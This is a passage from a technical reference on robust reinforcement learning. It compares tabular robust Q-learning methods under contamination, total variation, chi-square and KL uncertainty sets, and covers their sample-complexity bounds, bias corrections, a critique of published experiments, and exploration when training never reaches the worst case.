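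Choosing actions at random is the usual way to meet these conditions, but it can be very slow. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, and one action moves the agent forward while the other sends it back to the start. An agent that flips a fair coin reaches the last cell about once in a million steps and tries each action there about once in two million. If the agent could visit all 40 pairs of cells and actions equally often, it would try each pair once in 40 steps. The bound is therefore about 50,000 times larger with coin flips than with even visits.

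Mixing can be slow or fail entirely even when every state is easy to reach from some starting point. If a random walk finds the door between two parts of a building once in 10,000 steps, the mixing time is on the order of 10,000 steps. In the extreme case of a machine that stays broken, an agent without resets never leaves the broken state and learns nothing more about the working one. Restarting the simulator from randomly chosen states helps with both problems.

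All of this favours learning in a simulator. On a real machine, the same behaviour policy would have to keep taking the actions that the robust agent should learn to avoid.

### A shorter discount does the same job

In the worked step above, ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.81 would also have given 7.05, because the worst value was zero and $0.81 = 0.9 \cdot (1-0.1)$. The two methods also match across the whole problem, because a uniform radius makes the adversary's term a constant.

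To make this precise, write $\beta = \gamma(1-R)$, and let $Q_\beta$ and $V_\beta$ be the optimal Q-function and values of the ordinary problem with discount factor $\beta$. The robust Q-function is then

$$Q(s,a) = Q_\beta(s,a) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\min_x V_\beta(x).$$

We can check this by substituting $Q_\beta + c$, where $c$ is the added constant, into the right-hand side of the robust equation. This gives $Q_\beta + \beta c + \gamma R\,(\min_x V_\beta(x) + c)$. Since $\beta + \gamma R = \gamma$, this equals $Q_\beta + \gamma c + \gamma R \min_x V_\beta(x)$, which is $Q_\beta + c$ exactly when $c$ has the value in the formula. The two tables differ by $c$ in every entry, so the best action in each state is the same in both.

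With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.9405, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the robust problem has the same optimal policies as the ordinary problem with discount factor $\beta$, and takes this as a sign of the "limited applicability" of contamination sets. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) gives a related result for problems with a fail state, whose value is always zero. This makes the constant zero, so the robust equation for any given policy is an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor.

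The formula also gives a cheaper way to learn the robust table. The agent can run ordinary Q-learning with discount factor $\beta$ and add the constant at the end. Adding it multiplies the error by at most $(1-\beta)/(1-\gamma)$, or 5.95 in this example. Combined with the newer bound for ordinary Q-learning that Jiao and Li cite, this brings the first term down to

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\beta)^2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},$$

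which is about 3,500 times smaller than Wang and Zou's for the same $\gamma$ and $R$, constants and logarithms aside. For small errors, the robust problem is therefore easier to learn than the ordinary one with $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Eager rather than careful

The equivalence holds because, at every step, the adversary sends the agent to the worst state with probability $R$, and the agent can change neither the probability nor the destination. Its choices matter only until this first happens, which takes 20 steps on average if $R = 0.05$, so the agent does best to collect reward early.

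This can make the agent take more risks. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 when it arrives and nothing if it falls off a ledge. A short route takes 5 steps along the ledge, and the robot falls in 20% of attempts in the simulator. A safe detour takes 15 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route is worth $0.8 \cdot 0.99^5 \approx 0.76$ and the detour $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, so ordinary Q-learning chooses the detour. With $R = 0.05$, the discount factor is effectively 0.9405. The short route is then worth about 0.59 and the detour about 0.40, so the robust agent chooses the short route.

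The robust agent has solved its problem correctly. Its uncertainty set allows the adversary to throw the robot off the ledge from anywhere, even the middle of the detour, so a longer route is more dangerous. If the designer is worried about gusts of wind near the ledge, this set describes the wrong adversary. In other tasks, the set doesn't change the agent's route. For example, if a maze has deterministic moves and a single reward at the exit, the shortest route is best for every discount factor, so the robust and ordinary agents both take it.

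The designer can make the caution more selective by giving each state and action its own radius $R(s,a)$, as in the machine example. The target becomes $r + \gamma(1-R(s,a))V(s') + \gamma R(s,a)\min_x V(x)$, which is still unbiased and needs no extra memory if a simple rule supplies the radii. The designer can also forbid jumps to distant states. The minimum then differs from state to state, so cells next to the ledge lose value while the rest of the detour doesn't.

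An exception can also arise by accident in tasks whose episodes end. The derivation assumes that the adversary's term applies in every state, but if nothing more happens after an episode ends, the term applies only during the episode. When the lowest value is negative, the term acts as a small penalty for every further step, and the agent may learn to end the episode early.

### A fair baseline

With a uniform contamination radius, ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor reaches the same policy as robust Q-learning, using the same memory and slightly less computation. Many practitioners tune the discount factor anyway. Training with $\gamma = 0.95$ when the objective uses $\gamma = 0.99$ already gives the best robust policy for a contamination radius of $1 - 0.95/0.99$, or about 4%.

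Comparing robust Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning at the full discount factor therefore can't show that the adversary's term is useful, because the robust agent could win through its shorter discount alone. A fair comparison would run ordinary Q-learning with several discount factors, including $\gamma(1-R)$, and score all agents with the original $\gamma$. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* states that the shorter discount is a consequence of the robust objective, so tests in shifted environments should keep the original one.

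### The FrozenLake and CartPole experiments

Wang and Zou compared robust with ordinary Q-learning on two small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a 4×4 grid of slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. In CartPole, it must keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The behaviour policy chose each action with equal probability.

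The researchers perturbed only the training environment, where each action had a probability $p$ of sending the agent to a state picked uniformly at random. At each point in training, they ran the current table's policy in the unperturbed environment and averaged the discounted reward over 30 trajectories of 100 steps each. They used three settings, $p = R = 0.1$, $p = 0.05$ with $R = 0.2$, and $p = 0.1$ with $R = 0.2$.

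Overall, robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning on both tasks. Wang and Zou report that its advantage grew as $p$ and $R$ increased, and conclude that the method is robust to model uncertainty.

The experiments show that the robust agent copes better with this kind of flawed simulator, but they don't measure worst-case performance. The test environment contains no adversary and is outside the uncertainty set. With $p = 0.1$, the training environment gives each of the 16 cells on the ice a probability of at least $0.1/16$ of being the next state. Every member of a contamination set with $R = 0.1$ gives each cell at least 90% of that probability, or about 0.56%. In the unperturbed game used for testing, most cells have a probability of zero because the agent cannot reach them in one step. No radius below 1 would include that game, so the robust value learned in training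 does not guarantee the agent's performance in the test.

Wang and Zou also did not include a baseline with a lower discount factor. They used discount factors of 0.96 for FrozenLake and 0.95 for CartPole. The two radii reduce these to 0.864 and 0.768 for FrozenLake and to 0.855 and 0.76 for CartPole. Rewards are never negative in either task, so if the table starts at zero and the agent never updates the entries for states that end an episode, the lowest value stays at zero throughout training. Robust Q-learning then makes exactly the same updates as ordinary Q-learning with the lower discount factor. In that case, the published curves compare a planning horizon of 20 or 25 steps with one of about 4 or 7 steps.

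The shorter horizon may have helped by passing less noise from one state to the next, which is unrelated to any adversary. The noise comes from the large step sizes, which were 0.8 for FrozenLake and 0.2 for CartPole. For an error of 1 in FrozenLake, the theorem would require a step size of roughly a few millionths. With steps this large, each new observation overwrites much of what the agent has learned, so the table never settles. The experiments cannot separate the effect of reducing this noise from robustness.

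A more direct test would train the agent in the unperturbed game and then let an adversary send it to the worst state with probability $R$. Wang and Zou used this kind of test only on a taxi task, in a separate comparison with an adversarially trained agent. For FrozenLake, dynamic programming can compute the exact robust value of every learned policy without a simulated adversary, because the transition probabilities are known and there are only 16 states.

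## Robust Q-learning with a table: other uncertainty sets

An update from a single observed transition is correct on average for contamination sets but not for the other common sets. In the running example, an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under a total variation set of radius 0.1, the lowest mean is 5.8, but single-transition estimates average 6.12.

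The lowest mean of $V$ over the total variation set around a single observed state $s'$ is $(1-\sigma)V(s') + \sigma\min_x V(x)$, which is the contamination formula with $R = \sigma$. An agent that applies the total variation formula to single transitions therefore solves the contamination problem instead. If the radius is the same for every state and action, the agent learns the policy that ordinary Q-learning would learn with a smaller discount factor.

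Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler (KL) sets fail more completely. They never give probability to an outcome that the nominal distribution excludes, so the set around a single observed state contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on that state, and the adversary has no alternative to choose. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the update then reduces to ordinary Q-learning. In the example, the average is 6.8 for any radius. For the Wasserstein set with the three states in a row, the average is 6.37, while the correct answer is 6.2.

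### Why the worst case needs the whole distribution

Of 1,000 visits to the example's state and action, about 500 lead to the best next state, 300 to the middle one and 200 to the worst. A total variation adversary with radius 0.1 may redirect 100 of these visits to the worst state. It takes all 100 from the best state, and the agent loses 1,000 in total, or 1 per visit. The single-transition rule instead forces the adversary to take a tenth of each group. That means 50 visits from the best state, 30 from the middle one and 20 from the worst, where redirecting changes nothing. The loss is only 680, or 0.68 per visit. To choose which 100 visits to redirect, the total variation adversary has to know which outcomes are good for this state and action, and how common they are.

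The error always has the same sign. Write $f(p)$ for the lowest mean when the nominal distribution is $p$. For all the sets in this reference, $f$ is convex in $p$, because the formulas are maxima over expressions that are themselves linear or convex in $p$. If $\hat p$ is an estimate that equals $p$ on average, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat p)] \ge f(p),$$

so the agent overestimates the robust value. For contamination sets $f$ is linear and the two sides are equal.

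More training does not help, because it only brings the table closer to the wrong values. The errors also accumulate, because each state's value is used in the targets of other states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if every target were too high by 0.32, as in the total variation example, the values would end up too high by $0.99 \cdot 0.32/0.01 \approx 32$.

### Batches from a simulator

If the agent can restart a simulator in any state, it can draw several next states for the same state and action before it computes the worst case. It can discard each batch after the update, so it needs no transition table. In the total variation example, the error comes only from batches that miss the best state. For batches of up to ten draws, the error is $0.4 \cdot 0.5^n + 0.6 \cdot 0.2^n$, which is 0.32 for one draw, 0.12 for two, 0.026 for four and 0.0016 for eight. Under a chi-square set of the same radius,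 two draws lower the average from 6.8 to 6.18, still far above the correct 5.59.

*Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) analyses two algorithms that take this approach with KL sets. The simpler one is Q-learning with batches, except that each target is the worst case over the KL set around the batch's observed frequencies. The other uses variance reduction. It periodically uses a large batch to estimate the robust update of a reference table accurately. Between these estimates, it uses small batches to estimate only how the update changes as the current table moves away from the reference. These changes are small, so their estimates are less noisy.

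The bounds for KL sets depend on $p_{\min}$, the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. A KL adversary can make a rare disaster much more likely, but a batch that happens to miss the disaster gives it no weight at all. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the variance-reduced method needs about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4 p_{\min}^3}$$

transitions, according to Jiao and Li, who add that the analysis covers only radii up to about the size of $p_{\min}$. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, the factor $p_{\min}^{-3}$ alone is a million.

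### Correcting the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo

Larger batches shrink the bias without removing it. Multilevel Monte Carlo removes it entirely by adding a correction from a batch of random size. Liu and colleagues introduced the idea to robust Q-learning in 2022 for KL sets, and Wang, Velasquez and colleagues extended it to total variation, chi-square and Wasserstein sets for agents that maximise average reward per step. For one state and action, the estimate takes four steps:

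1. Draw a level $N = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ with probability $p_N = \psi(1-\psi)^N$, where $\psi$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states from the simulator and split them into two halves.
3. Compute the lowest mean around the first draw alone ($f_1$), around all the draws ($f_{\text{all}}$), and around each half ($f_A$ and $f_B$).
4. Return $f_1 + \big[f_{\text{all}} - \tfrac12(f_A + f_B)\big]/p_N$.

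Suppose $\psi = 0.6$, the level is 0, and the two draws lead to the states worth 10 and 6. Under total variation, $f_1$ is 9, $f_{\text{all}}$ is 7, and the two halves give 9 and 5.4, which average 7.2. The estimate is $9 + (7 - 7.2)/0.6 \approx 8.67$.

A single estimate like this can be far off, but the average is right. On average, the bracket at level $N$ equals the change in the result when the batch grows from $2^N$ to $2^{N+1}$ draws. Dividing by $p_N$ compensates for how rarely the agent draws that level. The average over all levels is therefore the single-draw result plus all the changes up to an infinitely large batch. In the example this gives $6.12 - 0.196 - 0.098 - 0.024 - \dots = 5.8$.

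The drawback is that the batch size has no upper bound. The expected number of draws is $2\psi/(2\psi-1)$, which is 6 for $\psi = 0.6$ and infinite for $\psi \le \tfrac12$. With $\psi = 0.6$, about one update in 10,000 needs 2,048 draws or more. Raising $\psi$ makes large batches rarer, but the correction then divides by smaller probabilities and becomes noisier.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, improved the estimator and proved the first sample bound for a model-free robust method. For a KL set of radius $\sigma$, the expected number of transitions is at most about

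$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5\, p_{\min}^6\, \sigma^4}.$$

When $p_{\min}$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, the last two factors multiply the bound by $10^{10}$. The bound also goes to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero. This must be a weakness of the method or its analysis, because the robust problem is then turning into the ordinary one, not getting harder. The later work on variance reduction fixed this with a bound that stays finite for small radii.

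*Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) caps the level, which limits the number of draws but introduces a small bias. If the agent in the example skips the correction whenever the level exceeds 2, it needs three draws on average and never more than eight. The remaining bias is 0.0016, the same as if it drew eight every time. The paper proves the first model-free sample bounds for total variation and chi-square sets, and improves the bound for KL sets. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) also uses a cap in the average-reward setting, and chooses it according to the accuracy the designer wants.

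### One trajectory and three learning speeds

An agent that cannot restart its environment at will has to make do with one transition at a time. Liang and colleagues solve this by spreading the batch over time. For a chi-square set, the lowest mean can also take the form

$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s'} p(s')\big(\eta - v(s')\big)_+^2}\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the best $\eta$ is about 18.9, and the formula gives 5.59 as before.

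The trouble with single transitions comes from the square root and from the choice of $\eta$. The expression under the root is an ordinary average, which the agent can learn over many visits, and it can take the root afterwards. For each state and action, the agent keeps two running averages $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the dual variable $\eta$, and the Q-value. After each transition to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates all four:

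$$\begin{aligned}
Z_1 &\leftarrow (1-\zeta_1)Z_1 + \zeta_1\big(\eta - V(s')\big)_+^2,\\
Z_2 &\leftarrow (1-\zeta_1)Z_2 + \zeta_1\big(\eta - V(s')\big)_+,\\
\eta &\leftarrow \eta + \zeta_2\big(1 - \sqrt{1+\sigma}\; Z_2/\sqrt{Z_1}\big),\\
Q &\leftarrow (1-\zeta_3)Q + \zeta_3\big[r + \gamma\big(\eta - \sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{Z_1}\big)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The third line moves $\eta$ in the direction that increases the expression in braces. The averages are only meaningful if $\eta$ hardly changes while the agent collects them, and $\eta$ can only settle if the Q-values hardly change. The step sizes therefore have to shrink at different rates, with $\zeta_1$ the largest and $\zeta_3$ the smallest. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, they are about 0.0025, 0.0016 and 0.0002 after a million steps.

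Liang and colleagues prove that the table converges to the robust Q-function with probability 1 for a family of sets that includes chi-square and KL, but they give no rate. In 2023, Yang and colleagues published a related single-trajectory method that penalises the adversary for moving away from the nominal model instead of setting a hard limit. Jiao and Li report that the error in its chi-square version shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$ after $t$ steps, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for ordinary Q-learning, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps instead of four.

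The experiments are more encouraging. A robot has to reach a goal along the edge of the water while wind pushes it in a random direction with probability 0.5. After 3 million training steps, the robust agents learned to walk away from the water first and then across, and they earned more reward than ordinary Q-learning when Liang and colleagues raised the wind probability as high as 0.9. The estimated value converged about as fast as in ordinary Q-learning, and much faster than with Liu and colleagues' multilevel method.

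The robust agents also did better than ordinary Q-learning in the unchanged training environment. A perfectly trained ordinary agent would earn the highest possible discounted reward there, so part of the robust agents' advantage must come from imperfect training or from a score other than discounted reward. Contamination-based Q-learning performed about the same as ordinary Q-learning, or worse in strong wind, even with the best of several radii. Liang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, but a simpler explanation is that a uniform contamination radius only shortens the planning horizon, which does nothing to keep a robot away from the water.

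### Redirecting the best outcomes

Jiao and Li designed a method specifically for total variation sets. The adversary's best move in such a set is always to shift probability from the best next states to the worst one. The agent can imitate this on real transitions by replacing some of the good next states it observes with the worst state in its table. It then makes an ordinary Q-learning update.

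To decide which ones to replace, the agent needs a threshold $\tau$ for each state and action. The probability of a next state worth more than $\tau$ must be less than $\sigma$, and the probability of one worth at least $\tau$ must be $\sigma$ or more. The agent keeps next states below the threshold and replaces those above it. At exactly $\tau$, it replaces the observed state with probability

$$\frac{\sigma - \Pr(V > \tau)}{\Pr(V = \tau)}.$$

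In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold is 10 and this probability is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. If the agent redirects 20% of the visits that land on the best state, the average is $0.5 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 6 = 5.8$, which equals the lowest mean. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the threshold would be 6, and the agent would redirect every visit that lands on the best state and a third of those that land on the middle one.

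The threshold is the best $\eta$ in the total variation formula given earlier. With $\eta = 10$, that formula turns the three observations into 9, 5 and −1, which again average 5.8. An agent that knows the threshold needs no other information about the distribution to make an unbiased update from a single transition.

The agent finds the threshold by bisection, with the values held fixed:

1. Start with an interval that certainly contains the threshold, from −0.1 to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
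2. Over a set number of visits to the state and action, count how often the next state is worth more than the midpoint.
3. If the share is above $\sigma$, the threshold lies in the upper half of the interval. If it is below $\sigma$, it lies in the lower half.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and the example's values, the first three midpoints are about 50, 25 and 12.4. No next state has a value that high, so the upper end of the interval moves down each time. The fourth midpoint is about 6.2. The next state's value exceeds it in half of the visits, and the interval then narrows toward 10. After fourteen rounds, the interval is shorter than 0.01.

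The agent keeps both ends of the final interval because even a tiny error in a single threshold could change the average reward a lot. A threshold of 9.99 instead of 10 would make it redirect every visit to the best state and get an average of 1.8, while 10.01 would make it redirect none and get 6.8. The agent leaves next states below the interval unchanged, redirects those above it, and randomises for those inside. It computes the redirection probability from the shares it measured at the two ends, which are 0.5 and 0 here and give 0.2 again. States inside the interval have almost the same value, so it matters little which of them the agent redirects.

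Each threshold belongs to one particular set of values, which change as the agent learns. Jiao and Li therefore divide training into stages. During stage $k$, the agent updates its Q-table with the values from the end of stage $k-2$, for which it estimated the thresholds during stage $k-1$. It uses the same transitions to estimate thresholds for the values from the end of stage $k-1$, ready for the next stage. The update is

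$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_k)Q(s,a) + \alpha_k\big[r + \gamma V_{k-2}(\tilde s)\big],$$

where $\tilde s$ is either the observed next state or its replacement.

The agent stores about 11 numbers for each state and action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is roughly 110,000 numbers, compared with 10 million for a transition table.

Some details suit the proof better than a practical implementation. The step sizes and the number of visits per bisection round depend on $\mu_{\min}$, the share of steps that the behaviour policy spends on the rarest state-action pair, and the designer usually doesn't know this value. The first stage also uses more than a third of all transitions, but the agent learns only the immediate rewards from them because it treats every next state as worth zero.

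### What the methods require

The resampling method brings the table to within $\varepsilon$ of the robust Q-function, with high probability, after about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\mu_{\min}\max\{\sigma,\,1-\gamma\}\,(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\min}}$$

transitions. As in the bound for contamination sets, the behaviour policy must keep visiting every state and action, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how quickly the starting state stops mattering.

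For comparison, a model-based method draws the same number of next states from a simulator for every state and action and records the observed frequencies. It then solves the robust Bellman equation by iteration, with the uncertainty sets centered on those frequencies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents bounds for this method with total variation and chi-square sets. The table omits constants and logarithms.

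| Method | Set | Data access | Memory | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel correction, Wang, Si and colleagues | KL | simulator | $SA$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5p_{\min}^6\sigma^4}$ |
| Variance-reduced batches | KL | simulator | $SA$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4p_{\min}^3}$ |
| Three learning speeds, Liang and colleagues | chi-square, KL | one trajectory | $SA$ | converges, no bound |
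| Penalty method, Yang and colleagues | chi-square | one trajectory | $SA$ | $\dfrac{(1-\gamma)^{-6}+t_{\text{mix}}^3}{\mu_{\min}^9\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^9}$ |
| Single-transition update, Wang and Zou | contamination | one trajectory | $SA$ | $\dfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}+\dfrac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$ |
| Resampling, Jiao and Li | total variation | one trajectory | $SA$ | $\dfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}+\dfrac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$ |
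| Resampling, Jiao and Li | total variation | simulator | $SA$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}$ |
| Model-based, Chen and colleagues | total variation | simulator | $S^2A$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}$ |
| Model-based, Chen and colleagues | chi-square | simulator | $S^2A$ | $\dfrac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\Big(1+\dfrac{\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$ |
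| Ordinary Q-learning | none | one trajectory | $SA$ | $\dfrac{1}{\mu_{\min}\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}+\dfrac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$ |

*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024), which treats uncertainty sets made up of finitely many models, warns that bounds for different kinds of data access are not directly comparable. With a simulator, the agent can sample rare states directly, while a single-trajectory method has to reach them, and its bound accounts for this through $\mu_{\min}$. Rows for different sets also describe different problems, so a smaller bound does not make one set a better choice than another.

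Suppose the agent visits 1,000 state-action pairs equally often, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a mixing time of 1,000 steps, a radius of 0.1 and an error just under 1. The resampling bound is then about $10^{10}$ transitions, and the bound for ordinary Q-learning is about $10^{11}$. The bound for the penalty method is around $10^{57}$, which mainly shows that the analysis is very loose.

### When robustness makes learning cheaper

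It may seem odd that the robust agent's bound is ten times smaller than the ordinary agent's. The reason is that a total variation adversary makes the states more alike. From anywhere, it can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so even the best state cannot be worth much more than the worst one. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest robust values, with rewards between 0 and 1. The lowest mean of the next value is at most $(1-\sigma)M + \sigma m$, so $M \le 1 + \gamma(1-\sigma)M + \gamma\sigma m$. Subtracting $m$ from both sides and using $m \ge 0$ gives

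$$M - m \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the values differ by at most about 9, while in the ordinary problem they can differ by 100. The targets therefore vary less from one transition to the next, and the agent needs fewer transitions to average out the noise. If $\sigma$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$, the adversary is too weak to reduce the variation much, and the two bounds agree.

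The reduction is partly due to the bound using absolute error. An error of 1 is 1% of the range when values range over 100, but about 11% when they range over 9. If we instead require an error of 0.1 in the robust problem, which is again about 1% of the range, the bound rises to about $10^{12}$ transitions, ten times the bound for ordinary Q-learning with an error of 1.

Chi-square sets have no such advantage. Chen and colleagues give a lower bound of about $\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\big(1+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\big)$ on the number of transitions any method needs. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 11 times the bound for the ordinary problem. They attribute the increase to the shape of the set, which depends strongly on the nominal distribution at its centre, so small errors in estimating that distribution can grow.

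Suppose an action leads to disaster with probability 0.001. A chi-square adversary with radius 0.1 can raise this to about 0.011. But an agent that samples the action 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no disaster. It then estimates the probability as zero, which the adversary cannot raise, so an estimation error of 0.001 becomes an error of about 0.011 in the worst-case probability. A total variation adversary with the same radius can raise the true probability to 0.101 and the estimate of zero to 0.100, so the error stays at 0.001.

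For total variation, the lower limit matches the model-based method's bound up to constants and logarithms. Jiao and Li extend this limit to a single trajectory by replacing $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$. The main term of their own bound is larger than the limit by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in the example. Ordinary Q-learning has the same gap to its own limit, and researchers have proved that the gap is unavoidable for the plain algorithm but that variance reduction removes it. Jiao and Li conjecture that the gap is unavoidable for their algorithm too, and leave open whether variance reduction would close it.

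The real gap may be wider, because the two results bound different errors. The lower limit applies to the robust value of the learned policy, while the bound of Jiao and Li applies to the entries of the table. Even if every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state can fall short of the best robust value by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent loses nothing if the value of the best action in each state exceeds the value of every other action by more than $2\varepsilon$, but small differences between actions require a much more accurate table.

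## Exploring when the worst case is never seen in training

The tabular methods described so far need either a simulator that can restart in any state or a behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that has neither must decide for itself what to try. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can neglect a state that it almost never reaches, because that state hardly affects its reward, but in a robust problem the adversary may send it there.

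### A repair the agent never practises

Suppose the agent can now repair the machine when it breaks. An episode lasts three steps, the machine starts out working, and every step in which it works earns a reward of 1. The agent can try to repair a broken machine in one of two ways. One succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The machine never breaks in the simulator, so the agent can't try either repair there.

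With a total variation set of radius 0.1, the adversary can break a working machine with probability 0.1 and lower each repair's chance of success by 0.1. The robust value is then 2.79 if the agent plans to use the better repair and 2.71 if it plans to use the worse one. The agent could not learn which repair is better from even a million episodes in this simulator, but a few trials would be enough if the simulator could start with a broken machine.

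The usual measure of how well an agent explores is its regret. If the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its robust regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^{*}_{\text{rob}}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_{\text{rob}}(s_1)\Big],$$

where $V^{*}_{\text{rob}}$ is the best robust value and $s_1$ the starting state. The values here are undiscounted sums over an episode of $H$ steps, so they lie between 0 and $H$ if each reward is between 0 and 1. If the regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average gap shrinks to zero, and a policy picked at random from those the agent has used is close to the best one. The agent cannot observe its robust regret. In the example it earns 3 in every training episode, whichever repair it has in mind.

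Training looks the same whichever repair is better, so the agent cannot learn from it which one to choose. In at least one of the two cases, the agent therefore loses an average of at least 0.04 per episode, and its regret grows in proportion to $K$. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-state problem of this kind to prove that every algorithm has linear regret on at least one total variation problem. In longer versions of the problem, the regret reaches the order of $\sigma H K$.

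Lu and colleagues note that learning is still hopeless if the breakdown can occur in training but has a probability of only $2^{-H}$ per step. For $H = 40$, the agent would wait about a trillion steps on average for its first chance to try a repair.

### Assumptions that make exploration possible

A fail state earns no reward, and the agent can never leave it. The original machine has a fail state because it stays broken. If rewards are never negative, no state has a lower value, so a total variation adversary can move all the probability it shifts to the fail state, where the agent's choices make no difference. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, prove that transitions to any other state are then at most as likely in the worst-case model as in training. The agent can therefore learn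 what it needs to know for the worst case from ordinary experience.

Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, a vanishing minimal value, which requires only that the best robust value is zero in at least one state. The agent may be able to leave that state in training, as long as the adversary can prevent it from earning anything for a whole episode. An example is a state without reward whose only exit has a probability of $\sigma$ or less, since the adversary can close it. Under this condition the lowest mean over a total variation set equals

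$$(1-\sigma)\min_{q}\sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') \quad\text{with}\quad q(s') \le \frac{p(s')}{1-\sigma}.$$

The adversary removes a fraction $\sigma$ of the value and can then only reweight outcomes that occur in training. With the values 10, 6 and 0 from the running example and $\sigma = 0.1$, the reweighted probabilities are 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. The mean value is then 6.44, and multiplying it by $1 - \sigma = 0.9$ gives 5.8, as before.

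Both conditions suit tasks in which the worst outcome is final, such as when a robot falls and cannot get up, but they exclude tasks in which recovery matters. The designer can always add an imaginary fail state to the repairable machine, but then the adversary sends the agent there instead of causing a breakdown that the agent could repair. The robust value drops to 2.71 with either repair, which is still a valid guarantee for the original problem, but the agent gains nothing by learning to repair the machine.

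Lu and colleagues also apply their method to inventory control, where the fail state represents a backlog of orders above a fixed limit. Once the backlog passes the limit, the reward is zero for the rest of the episode. A real firm would keep trading and try to catch up, so this model fits only if such a backlog really is a disaster.

When the minimal value vanishes, their algorithm needs $\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $S$ states, $A$ actions and an error of $\varepsilon$. This bound and those below omit constants and logarithms. At $\sigma = 0$ it matches the best possible bound for ordinary reinforcement learning. Once $\sigma$ exceeds $1/H$, a larger radius again reduces the number of episodes needed.

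He and colleagues instead assume that training covers the worst case well enough. Let $d^{\pi}_h(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in training, and $q^{\pi}_h(s)$ the same probability under its worst-case model. Their supremal visitation ratio is

$$C_{vr} = \sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q^{\pi}_h(s)}{d^{\pi}_h(s)}.$$

In the repair example, the ratio is infinite. If the simulated machine broke with probability 0.001 per step, the adversary could raise this to 0.101, which gives a ratio of 101 at the second step. For total variation sets, the regret of the ORBIT algorithm is at most about $\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AH^4K}$ when $K$ is large. A proven lower bound shows that every algorithm has regret of at least about $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$ on some problems, so some dependence on the ratio is unavoidable.

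The condition must hold for every policy the agent might try, and the designer usually cannot check it without knowing the transition probabilities, but they can make it more likely to hold by adding faults to the simulator. If the simulated machine breaks in 1% of steps and the radius drops to 0.09, the adversary can still break the machine with probability 0.1, but the ratio at the second step is only 10.

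### Optimistic robust value iteration

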